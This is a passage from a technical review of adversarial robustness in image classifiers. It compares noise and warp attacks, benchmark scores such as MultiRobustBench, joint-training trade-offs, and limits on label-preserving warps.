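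The large ConvNeXt network has no resistance to L∞ noise, yet it withstands Elastic warps better than any adversarially trained network in the table. It differs from those networks in size, design and training data, so the comparison does not show which of these helped.

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks on nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, for a total of 180 attacks. They scored each network on each attack by dividing its accuracy by that of a ResNet-18 trained on that attack and multiplying by 100. The best average score over all 180 attacks was 67.76. The highest of the networks' lowest scores was 3.30, which means that every network did worse than random guessing on at least one attack.

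Warps were the hardest attacks to defend against. No network's average score across attack strengths exceeded 50.35 on stAdv or 38.48 on Elastic. Longer perceptual training raised the average over all attacks but lowered the worst score, which was on Elastic. Adding a million synthetic training images raised the average to 69.14 and left the worst score about the same. Larger ResNets generally did worse than smaller ones, perhaps because they overfitted to the training attack.

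Results from 2025 show the same gap between average and worst-case accuracy. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* tests networks on twelve attacks. A network trained on L∞ noise averaged 61.67% accuracy across the twelve, but its union accuracy, the share of images it classified correctly under every attack, was only 13.2%. The corresponding figures were 46.03% and 0.51% after L2 training, and 45.25% and 1.04% after stAdv training. The L∞-trained network scored at least 30.75% on each attack, well above its union accuracy, so different attacks fooled the network on different images.

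### Whether one network finds features that survive

The results of joint training suggest that a network can learn features that survive both noise and moderate rotations, but the table of union accuracies alone does not prove it. Tramèr and Boneh point out that rotated CIFAR-10 images have black corners, so a network could use one set of features when the corners are black and another when they aren't. It would then resist both attacks without any feature that survives both.

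The mixed attack tests this possibility by rotating an image and adding noise at the same time. The CIFAR-10 network still labelled 56.0% of images correctly. A network that simply switched between two specialized sets of features would probably do much worse, since the network trained only on rotations had no resistance to noise. Some features therefore seem to survive both kinds of change, at least when each change stays below its full budget.

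Features robust to two kinds of attack at once may be hard to learn from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs. Networks trained against both attacks fitted their training data perfectly but did much worse on test images under attack. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks memorized examples because they failed to find enough features robust to both.

The shortfall from joint training also grows with the perturbation budgets. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* compares joint training on L∞ and Elastic attacks with training on each alone. The table gives scores relative to the best specialized networks, as defined above.

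| Training budgets | L∞ score, L∞ alone | L∞ score, joint | Elastic score, Elastic alone | Elastic score, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ 4/255, Elastic 2 | 72.1 | 68 | 68 | 63 |
| L∞ 8/255, Elastic 4 | 82.6 | 35 | 81 | 65 |
| L∞ 16/255, Elastic 8 | 89.1 | 69 | 91 | 43 |

Joint training lost about 4 or 5 points on each attack at the smallest budgets, but 20 on noise and 48 on warps at the largest. The middle row doesn't fit this pattern for L∞ noise, possibly because training was unstable. Features that survive small changes of both kinds therefore appear fairly common, while those that survive large changes of both kinds appear rare or hard to learn.

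These experiments also test smooth warps directly, which the original stAdv study did not. Among ImageNet photographs that a ResNet-50 classified correctly, the share still classified correctly after the Elastic attack rose from about 6% to 22% with L∞ training. On ImageNet-100, Laidlaw and colleagues found that accuracy under stAdv rose from zero to 4.6% after L∞ training and to 22.8% after L2 training. Adversarial training in a norm ball therefore gives some protection against smooth warps, which partly supports the narrow reading.

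In Laidlaw and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, training against stAdv gave almost no robustness to L∞ noise, with 53.9% accuracy under stAdv and 0.1% under the noise. They also found that L2 noise and stAdv fooled the network on only partly overlapping sets of images. A network can evidently learn features that survive warps but not noise, such as faint stripes, which are still detectable after a shift.

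In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, the networks with union accuracies above 20% also lost between 11 and 23 points of natural accuracy. Milder methods reduce natural accuracy less but provide less robustness. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of simple image changes, raised a ResNet-50's Elastic score from 24.9 to 38.8 and slightly increased its natural accuracy.

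### Warps that change the true label

Every wider perturbation set needs an outer limit, because a large enough warp turns one object into another. Half a turn makes a 6 into a 9, and bending the top of a 4 can do the same. With 𝒪 again standing for the label people give an image, the set of warps allowed for x must satisfy

$$\mathcal{O}(T(x)) = y \quad \text{for every } T \in \mathcal{T}(x)$$

Training on a warp that breaks this condition, with the original label attached, would teach the network a mistake.

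A single limit on displacement cannot match this condition exactly. Moving the top of a 4 by two pixels may close a gap and change the digit, while moving a straight stroke two pixels along its length leaves the digit the same. Two pixels is a fourteenth of the width of an MNIST image but less than a hundredth of the width of a 224-pixel photograph. The limit would have to depend on the image and on where the movement happens.

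Small warps also add up. A 6 can become a 9 through 180 turns of one degree, none of which changes the digit noticeably. If a classifier had to keep its label under every one-degree turn of every possible image, it would have to give the 6 and the 9 the same label. This limits the proof by Yang and colleagues that invariance need not reduce accuracy. The proof relies on separate sets of images, which chains of small warps can connect, so some loss of accuracy near the boundary may be unavoidable. A fixed limit measured from each original image prevents such chains, but the allowed versions of a slanted 4 and a narrow 9 may still overlap.

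Benchmarks deal with the problem only roughly. The first version of ImageNet-UA stopped increasing an attack's strength when images began to confuse people or when a network trained on the attack fell below 25% accuracy. For the Elastic attack on photographs, the largest displacement limit was 16 pixels, where the trained network's accuracy was 22.5%. On CIFAR-10, where the stopping rule used only network accuracy, the largest limit was 8 pixels, a quarter of the image's width, and accuracy was 27.8%. The actual movements are usually smaller than these limits because the attack smooths the displacements after applying them. The expanded version of the benchmark added a human study to check that medium-strength attacks preserve what the images show.

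When even a network trained on a warp attack does badly against it, either the network lacks features that survive the warp or the warp has removed what made the object recognizable. Both benchmarks divide by the trained network's accuracy in some form, which cannot distinguish between these causes. Measuring how often people correctly label the same warped images would distinguish between them.
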